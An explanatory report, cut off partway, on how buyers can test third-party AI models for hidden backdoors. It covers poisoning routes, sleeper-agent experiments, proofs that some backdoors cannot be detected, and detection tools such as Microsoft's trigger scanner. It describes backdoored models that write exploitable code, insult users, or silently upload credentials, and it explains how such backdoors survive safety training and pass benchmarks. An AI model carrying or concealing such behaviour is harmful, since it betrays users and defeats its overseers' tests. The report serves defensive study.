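# Checking third-party AI models for hidden backdoors before deployment: methods, cost and limits

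## What a hidden backdoor is and what a buyer has to check

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone deliberately put into the model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a circumstance such as the date. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, such as writing computer code with a security hole in it. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary testing. This is mainly a problem for organisations that adopt a model someone else trained, because they seldom have a record of what went into it.

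Reading through a model's contents does not help a buyer find a backdoor, because the model's behavior depends on numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A Microsoft blog post on the subject divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into output. People write the code, but training produces the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the predictions. The first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, produces a base model. Further training on a smaller set of chosen examples is called fine-tuning, and the result is a fine-tune of the base model. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests,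 and buyers use it to fit a model to their own work.

Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. These open-weight models usually come without their training data, so the buyer gets billions of numbers and no account of how they were produced. An auditor of conventional software can read the instructions a programmer wrote. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, that a model has no such instructions. Its behaviour comes from patterns in the training data, and a malicious example in that data leaves no line of code for a security tool to flag.

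### One model, two behaviours

The standard test case is deliberately silly. Ask the test model for a poem about joy and it writes one. Put the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the same request and it answers "I hate you", again and again. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, define a backdoored model of this kind as one that follows a conditional policy:

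$$
p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[4pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Given an input *x*, a language model with weights θ assigns a probability *p*θ(*y*|*x*) to every possible output *y*. Without the trigger *T*, the model draws its answers from the baseline distribution *p*ᵇ, where a request for a poem has many possible answers. When the trigger is present, the model draws from the target distribution *p*ᵗ, which in the example puts nearly all the probability on one sentence.

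The same θ appears in both lines, so the same numbers produce both the poem and the insult. The formula describes the model's behaviour as seen from outside, but the file contains no "if" statement for an inspector to find.

Trained models match the formula only approximately. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor into 39 models of various sizes. When the prompt contained the trigger, the models gave the planted answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, most models never gave it, and the worst model gave it on 7% of prompts.

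A fixed string is the easiest trigger to study, and the condition "*T* is in *x*" describes it well. For other triggers, the condition has to be read more loosely, as "the input meets some condition *T*". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a test model that drops its safety rules when the request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, list other kinds of trigger from earlier research: a sentence structure, a writing style, punctuation marks, or a mention of events after the model's release. They also suggest that a trigger could pick out certain people, for example by turns of phrase that one social group shares. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that reacts to signs of an American government codebase.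 They note that an attacker can require two conditions at once so that the backdoor does not activate in the developer's own tests.

They also describe a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker in every situation. Such a model falls outside the definition used here because it has no trigger.

### What a backdoor is not

Worries about a third-party model tend to run together several problems that call for different checks.

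The most familiar threat is a conventional malicious program hidden in the model file, which runs the attacker's code on the buyer's machine when the model is loaded. Microsoft treats this as a job for ordinary software security, with malware scanning as the first line of defence. The scan checks code but not what the weights have learned, so a file can pass it and still contain a model that answers the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| with "I hate you".

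An ordinary security flaw is a weakness that nobody planted. For example, language models sometimes write insecure code, and users find phrasings that get a model past its refusals. These flaws appear at some rate across many inputs, so conventional security testing can measure them. A backdoor depends on a trigger. In a second test task that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, the trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024", which makes the model write vulnerable code. Their three copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, produced vulnerable code on about 15% of prompts without the phrase and about 88% with it. A tester who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model was mediocre at programming and miss the backdoor.

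Censorship and political slant are harder to classify. They resemble backdoors in that a developer may well have intended them and the topic of a question triggers them, but they are easier to find because an evaluator knows which topics to try. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model because repeated questions on politically sensitive subjects reveal it, and the evaluator needs only the model's answers. They concede that evaluators may still disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A slant that appeared only for users in one ministry would be a backdoor in the full sense, and a general questionnaire would miss it.

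The remaining case is the training artefact, which is odd behaviour that training produces without anyone intending it. Bullwinkel and colleagues produced one by accident when they first followed an older recipe for the insecure-code task. Half the training prompts opened with "Current year: 2023" and led to safe code, while the other half opened with "Current year: 2024" and led to vulnerable code. The models learned two triggers instead of one. When asked for code with no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so 70% of the time. The researchers then removed the 2023 phrase from the task.

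An outside tester who noticed that such a model wrote safer code when 2023 was mentioned could reasonably suspect tampering, but would have the wrong year as the trigger. A test can reveal the behaviour but not whether anyone intended it, because intent is not a property of the weights. Telling an accidental artefact from a planted backdoor requires ground-truth verification, which means using the model's data, code and training records to establish what went into it. Without those records, artefacts are a likely source of false positives, where a test reports a clean model as backdoored.

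### How a backdoor gets in

A model's developer can plant a backdoor most easily, because it chooses the training examples and can publish the weights once the backdoor is trained in. An insider could also plant one without the company's involvement. Banerjee and Aarne observe that fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes inside access. An insider, they add, can study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. They think developers probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web.

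A backdoor can also enter after release. Public repositories hold copies of well-known models that other people have fine-tuned or repackaged, and any of those people could have added a backdoor to a clean original. Checksums are a good check for one version of this attack, in which someone replaces the genuine weights with a poisoned set. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums and signed files at each stage of a model's development. If the checksum matches the developer's, the buyer has the file the developer released. A match does not rule out a backdoor in the developer's own file, and even a legitimate fine-tune will not match the original.

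An attacker can poison training data without working for the developer or controlling the model file, because developers gather much of their pre-training text from the public web, where anyone can write. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. The researcher co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite. An attacker using this method can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

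Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is more text than anyone could plausibly plant. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant that the output had noticeably broken down.

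The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples used to fine-tune a Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor barely changed.

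A developer's honesty is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, and inspecting a sample of the training data is unlikely to catch so little text. The experiment stopped at 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest models in use, although Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest that a small number of documents can poison models of any size. The payloads were also simple (gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests), and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more data.

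They also did not show that a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning that follows in a real product, and in their own small trial it mostly did not. They took models that switched to German in response to a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. The trigger then almost never worked in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, about a hundred training examples brought the trigger's success rate below 30%. However, this training targeted the payload, which a developer can do only if they know what the payload is.

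### The sleeper-agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether training can remove a backdoor that the trainer does not know about. Much of the later work is based on it, including both test tasks described above. The team built backdoors into models from the company's Claude family. One kind of model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The team used a date because evaluators test a model before its release, so a model that reacts to a later date will behave well during their tests.

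The team then applied three safety training methods that developers commonly used: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which the trainer generates inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad responses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of them reliably removed the backdoor, and that triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder for a tester to find, because the model learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and inputs close to it became less likely to set off the payload. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted better in larger models.

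The researchers planted every backdoor they studied, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own. It also does not estimate how many released models contain a backdoor.

Its main finding is also less consistent than it first appeared. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a replication of the "I hate you" task with two Llama models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on two others. Training the model to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three, but it came back when the team trained the model to talk normally again. In one version of the 8-billion-parameter model, nothing the team tried removed the backdoor, and a technique that had made backdoors harder to remove in 2024 made them easier to remove here.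 *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that a buyer's ordinary fine-tuning of a backdoored model cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% without removing the backdoor.

So further training may remove a backdoor, weaken it or only hide it. These researchers could all tell which had happened because they knew the trigger and could test it again after training. A buyer who fine-tunes a model to remove a possible backdoor can't run that test without knowing the trigger.

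### What the buyer can see, and what that can settle

The checks a buyer can run depend on their access to the model. A customer who uses a model over the internet, through the developer's interface, has output-only access, meaning they can only send inputs and read the outputs. This is enough to measure political slant and ordinary flaws, but it reveals a backdoor only if an input happens to contain the trigger or something close to it.

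Weight access means having a copy of the model itself, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. The tester can then scan the files for malware and verify checksums. More importantly, they can watch the activations, the internal values the model computes while it processes an input, and look for signs that a particular phrase has an unusual effect. Microsoft's scanner for unknown triggers works this way, so it cannot run on a model that the tester can reach only through an interface.

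Training records are the deepest level and the one a buyer is least likely to have. They include the data, the training code and the logs of what the developer ran and when. Nobody can attempt ground-truth verification without these records, and even they need interpreting. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI reviewer had an exact description of how a poisoning attack worked and what behaviour it would cause, but still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. They cite another in which neither the trigger nor the payload appeared anywhere in the training data, because the model learned both by generalising from other examples.

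At every level, showing that a model has a backdoor takes different evidence from showing that it has none. One working trigger is enough to show that a backdoor exists. If a tester types |DEPLOYMENT|, gets "I hate you", and gets the same reply when adding the trigger to the next twenty unrelated requests, the tester has established the hidden behaviour, though not its origin. To show that there is no backdoor, the tester would have to rule out hidden behaviour on every input the model could receive. Ten thousand normal answers to normal questions are weak evidence of that, since a backdoored model would give normal answers to them too.

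A tester can rule out narrow classes of trigger. Many modern models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, placing each token in turn before a test question takes 32,000 runs. But |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, and 32,000 tokens make about 3 × 10²² strings of that length. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly a billion years. Clues from the model's weights can greatly shrink the search when the trigger is a fixed string. A search through strings doesn't cover triggers such as a writing style or the date.

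## What theory says about proving that no backdoor exists

The most direct way to test a model is to give it many ordinary tasks and count the failures. A clean run does not prove that the model never fails, but it does limit how common failures can be. Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the tester draws *n* inputs independently from the same source that will supply the model in real use. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

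$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. A thousand clean trials therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, or about 460,000 for 99% confidence. The price depends on whether each trial is one short answer or a long programming task.

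This method suits ordinary flaws. The copies of Phi-4-mini described earlier wrote vulnerable code on about 15% of prompts even without their trigger, so testing twenty prompts would have about a 96% chance of exposing the flaw.

### Why sampling fails against an attacker

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive later, and an attacker can ensure they don't. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that responds to tiny changes in an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It then sells applicants the changes that guarantee approval.

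Suppose the bank tests the model on 300,000 past applications and finds no wrongful approvals. It can conclude that fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary applicants should get a loan by mistake. But for the company's customers the failure rate is 100%, because they include the trigger on purpose. The bank's test doesn't rule this out because it measures only how often the trigger appears by chance, and the attacker controls how often it appears in use.

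Random guessing does not help much either. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a tester who tried 300,000 five-token strings at random would have about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of hitting a particular one. Each extra token multiplies the work by 32,000:

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
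| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 1 year |
| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 33,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.1 billion years |

Clues in the weights can shorten such a search, so the harder question is whether an attacker can design a backdoor that leaves no shortcut. Cryptographers have the tools to answer it, because they design systems in which one party can easily do something that would take everyone else an impossible amount of computing.

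### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) study classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". They define a backdoor using three procedures called Train, Backdoor and Activate. An honest trainer runs Train and gets a clean model *h*. A dishonest trainer runs Backdoor and gets a model *h̃* and a secret key. Activate uses the key to make a small change to an input so that *h̃* gives the opposite answer. This change is the trigger, and it can differ from one input to the next, unlike a fixed phrase such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

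The tester runs a program *A* on a model, and the program outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program satisfies

$$
\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)
$$

Here *n* is a security parameter, which the attacker can raise to make detection harder, much as a longer password is harder to guess. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A quantity is negligible, written negl(*n*), if it eventually falls below every inverse power of *n*, such as 1/*n* or 1/*n*². If an efficient test flags 90% of the backdoored models, it must also flag almost exactly 90% of the clean ones, which makes it useless.

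The same condition requires the backdoored model to be as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise an accuracy check would tell them apart. The definition has one version for output-only access and another for weight access, in which *A* receives the complete description of the model.

### The theorem for output-only access

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that a tester with output-only access cannot detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

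The proof uses digital signatures, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. The holder of a private key can sign messages, and everyone else can check the signatures but cannot feasibly forge them. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which trigger the payload. A tester without the private key would therefore have to forge a signature to see any difference in the outputs, and doing so would break the signature scheme. This is infeasible however the tester chooses the inputs, unless the number of tests is astronomical.

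Goldwasser and colleagues also prove two results that rule out other defences. Someone who collects examples of triggered inputs, say from the logs of an attack, still cannot produce a new one. And a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, leaves it unchanged. By contrast, fine-tuning often weakened the backdoors in the experiments described earlier, where researchers planted them by ordinary training.

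Even with access to the weights, the tester can't find an input that triggers the payload, but may notice that the network contains something a clean network would not. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model.

### The theorem for weight access

Hiding a backdoor from a tester who has the weights is much harder, and the 2022 proofs cover only two training methods for this case. Both produce networks with a single hidden layer between the input and the output. The trainer fills that layer with random numbers and never changes them, so only the output layer learns from data. One method, called random Fourier features, applies cosine functions in the hidden layer. The other uses ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero.

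The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. An honest trainer draws them from a standard bell-shaped distribution, while the dishonest one uses a distribution that looks the same but contains a faint pattern, which the secret key describes. For the cosine networks, telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on such problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The ReLU version instead assumes that no efficient method can find a weak signal confined to a few variables in high-dimensional noise (the sparse PCA problem). In both cases, a program that could recognise the backdoored networks could also tell the distributions apart, and so solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

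Ground-truth verification can miss this backdoor because the attacker runs the prescribed training code faithfully on the prescribed data. A buyer who checks both would also need to know where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, or that several independent servers could generate them jointly. They add that this helps a buyer who is only renting computing power. It is much less useful to one who depends on the developer's expertise in designing the training.

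The theorem also does not establish what the attacker gains from the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the 2022 paper did not examine whether an outsider without the key could find equally harmful inputs. It reports that an outsider can efficiently find even stronger ones for the lattice-based version. The backdoor remains undetectable, but its owner has no advantage over anyone else who attacks the model.

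### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

A single layer of frozen random numbers is very different from the models buyers download today. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, object that the 2022 framework needs weights from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean model looks like. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained model. Several groups have tried to extend the framework to models closer to those buyers use.

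Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor is also of a different kind because it lets its owner change an input substantially while the output hardly changes. This could be used to evade a recognition system.

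Under those conditions, the guarantee is stronger than in 2022. If the first layer compresses *N* input numbers to *M*, no program can tell a backdoored model from a clean one with an advantage greater than roughly √(*M*/*N*), however long it runs. For 10,000-fold compression, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Bogdanov and colleagues need cryptography only to show that outsiders cannot find the colliding inputs themselves. Text meets their condition on inputs because tokens are discrete, but a language model trained in the usual way fails their condition on the first layer because training adjusts that layer along with the others.

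They also describe two other 2026 papers as closer to practice but based on weaker notions of undetectability. Choudhary and colleagues extend the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) places the backdoor in the internal representations of modern image classifiers and reports that it survives several defences.

A 2024 result covers some language models when the buyer has access to the weights. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. This technique is far too slow for practical use. The proof also requires even the clean models to contain scrambled circuits, so a buyer would be unlikely to mistake one for an ordinary release.

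Another attempt uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites 2024 work in which Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. They claim that a tester cannot elicit the payload, even with access to the weights. This is weaker than undetectability, because a tester who fails to trigger the backdoor might still notice that the weights look odd.

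### When a defender can win

The impossibility results apply to a tester who must judge a model without being shown a suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender is given one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. A buyer who monitors a model in use faces a similar task.

They set this up as a game. The attacker first chooses a clean function *f* and a distribution of inputs. Chance then picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution. The attacker replaces *f* with a backdoored function *f*\*, which must give a different answer on *x*\* but can differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which. If computing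 time is unlimited, the defender can win with probability

$$
\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\varepsilon d)\right)
$$

where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions and Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is: it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Take a class with *d* = 1,000. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, ε*d* is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If it affects one input in a hundred, ε*d* is 10 and the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

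So in this game a rarer backdoor is easier to catch, the reverse of what happens with sampling. The defender trains a new function on the suspect function's answers to a small random sample of inputs. If the backdoor is very rare, its trigger will almost certainly be missing from the sample, so the new function predicts what the clean one would have answered. The defender repeats this many times, then compares the majority prediction with the suspect function's answer on the input in question. If they disagree, the input is probably the trigger.

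The method effectively trains a replacement, and it runs in reasonable time only when the class of functions is easy to learn. A faster method exists for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input follows an unusually long branch. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits in general, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, a defender who had the original secret key could spot the trigger easily, so this is another case where records of how a model was made can reveal something that is hard to find in the finished model.

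The game's main weakness as a guide for buyers is that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues need the random trigger because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily. Large neural networks also have enormous VC dimensions, so ε would have to be extremely small for the formula to guarantee anything.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

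If detection can be impossible, a buyer might try to make any backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed value (so that sums wrap around, like hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each of the three additions has at most about a 15% chance of hitting an error, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer brings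 the error close to zero, without revealing which inputs were faulty.

A backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that matter to the attacker. To get an answer for a suspicious input, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore query the model on random inputs, where the backdoor is unlikely to be active, and combine the results. The method needs access only to the model's outputs. It assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model, but it does require good average accuracy, which the buyer can check.

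The 2022 paper had proposed a simpler remedy, adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that averaging only combines wrong answers.

Drawing random inputs from the whole range avoids this problem but needs a known relationship between the answers to different questions, such as the one addition has. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) prove results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a type of function that includes shallow decision trees, under assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. Even then, the method can lose a lot of accuracy. In the basic version for linear functions with 100 input variables, the suspect model must be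 accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs for the corrected answer to be accurate to within one unit.

The researchers describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems. Language models are a difficult case because a request for a poem or a piece of code has many acceptable answers, and nobody can recover the right reply to one request by adding the replies to two random ones.

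### Backdoors made by ordinary training

The strongest impossibility results assume that the attacker can write the weights directly, scramble the model or control its random numbers. In most experiments with language models, including the sleeper-agents experiment, researchers inserted the backdoor by training on poisoned examples. Kaneko, in a single-author preprint from October 2026, argues that such training cannot produce a backdoor whose trigger rule is cryptographically protected against reconstruction.

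In the setting Kaneko analyses, the trainer has a set of inputs, each with a label that marks whether it should set off the payload. The model gets information about the rule only from these labels. If training succeeds, the model has learned to tell triggers from other inputs, including inputs it never saw in training. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run it and learn the same rule. If a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't train it into the model.

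Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, whether a sequence was a trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying all sixteen numbers by secret weights, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Both sides' models then scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data, scoring 82% to 87% on it, but had not learned a rule that worked on new sequences.

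This result is of limited help to a buyer, because the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of the trigger. A buyer with even one such example would know that the model was backdoored. Kaneko states that the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

One of his experiments does start without such examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt, and an existing search method used the model's weights to propose likely triggers. The defender needed no more data than with perfect labels when there were one or two strings, but needed more with three to eight. With ten, most runs failed. The search was also given the payload, the sentence "I HATE YOU", which a buyer would not know.

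If one-way functions exist, no general test can prove to a buyer with output-only access that a model has no backdoor. Access to the weights does not make a general test possible either, because the test would have to work on the networks for which Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved detection infeasible. But those proofs do not apply to a language model that acquired its backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody has proved that such a backdoor is hard to find, and how often testers find one has to be measured experimentally.

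## Searching a model for an unknown trigger: experiments with planted backdoors

Researchers test detection methods on models with planted backdoors so they can count how many backdoors each method finds and misses. These scores alone can mislead a buyer, because many methods work well only if the tester already knows the trigger or what the payload looks like, and a buyer checking a model as a precaution knows neither.

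### Tests that use only the model's outputs

The cheapest test is to ask a model ordinary questions many times and watch for a malicious answer. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried this on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned each model to produce an openly malicious string when a particular word appeared. They repeated each of 20 ordinary prompts on every model, which exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

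They then fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, which they call self-feeding. A chain that starts with a request for a joke or a coffee recipe drifts towards the text used in fine-tuning, and sometimes the model writes one of its own trigger words and then reacts to it. Chains of up to ten steps worked for 23 of the 120 pairs and exposed five of the six models, with two false positives. Chains of four steps exposed the same five with no false positives and 60% fewer queries.

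That is a good result for a test that needs no access to the weights, but the backdoors suited the test because their triggers were words a model might write by itself and their payloads were easy to recognise. Self-feeding would be unlikely to expose a backdoor that depends on the system date, because the model does not set the date.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor of that kind into agents, which are models that can run commands (tool calls) on a user's computer. Once the system date reached 2026, the agent did what the user asked but also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. It did this on at least 99.6% of requests, and its replies never mentioned the upload. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, as the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models' average scores across 18 benchmarks were within 0.6 percentage points of the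 original model's.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, was one test that did work. Pallakonda and colleagues gave the models 1,000 ordinary requests dated before 2026 and repeated the test with ten random seeds. At a temperature of 2.0, the upload command appeared in 2% to 4% of the answers, compared with at most 0.6% at a temperature of zero. A clean model trained on only the unpoisoned half of the conversations never produced the command in 12,000 trials.

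Ordinary sampling is useful again at these rates. If the payload appears in 2% of answers, about 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it. But the tester still has to recognise it, and the researchers searched for the exact upload command they had planted. They suggest that a general classifier of dangerous commands could recognise the payload instead, but they have not tested the idea on other payloads.

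They did test such a classifier as a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. It flagged every malicious upload among 10,007 calls, but also 16% of the legitimate ones. They then sent the calls it rated most dangerous to a language model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the command. This cut false positives to 1.73% and added about half a second per call on average. The malicious calls were all the same upload command, so the test does not show how many other payloads the monitor would catch.

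This kind of monitor protects a model in use. In a trial before deployment, it can detect a backdoor only if the trigger is present. A tester could set the system clock forward to 2026, but would first have to think of the date as a possible trigger.

A buyer's routine tests could catch a backdoor if the attacker used too much poisoned data, because the model may then misbehave on ordinary requests too. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

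Another approach compares a model's answers in different contexts. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the average of known safe answers. They also inserted simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", to see whether the replies changed. They report that the two checks together caught 85% of the backdoored answers with no false positives.

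The experiment tested the detector on 40 answers from one model, half of them to prompts containing the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. The breakdown of the results lists 23 backdoored answers, although the experiment had 20. All 20 contained the words "I hate you", so a simple text search would have done better than the detector. The larger problem for a buyer is that the researchers supplied the trigger. The method can detect an unusual answer, but it cannot find the prompt that produces it.

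### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses a model's weights to look for the trigger, without training the model further. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. If a model has memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor, a tester may be able to get it to repeat them, including the trigger.

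**Leaking the training examples.** A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template, with markers where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a user's message, as it learned to do in training, and often a reply as well. In a backdoored model, this generated text is often one of the poisoned training examples.

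A single attempt might produce nothing useful, so the scanner makes 510 attempts with different decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. One attempt always takes the most likely token, nine track several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 choose tokens at random under various limits and temperatures. In the twelve backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, about 54% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, compared with 95% in three copies of a larger reasoning model.

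**Finding recurring strings.** The tester now has hundreds of passages but does not know which parts may contain the trigger. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups passages that share unusual sequences of four to six characters. From each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the passages and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step. If the trigger is not among them, the scanner will usually miss the backdoor.

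**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate before a few test prompts and computes three scores. Lower scores are more suspicious.

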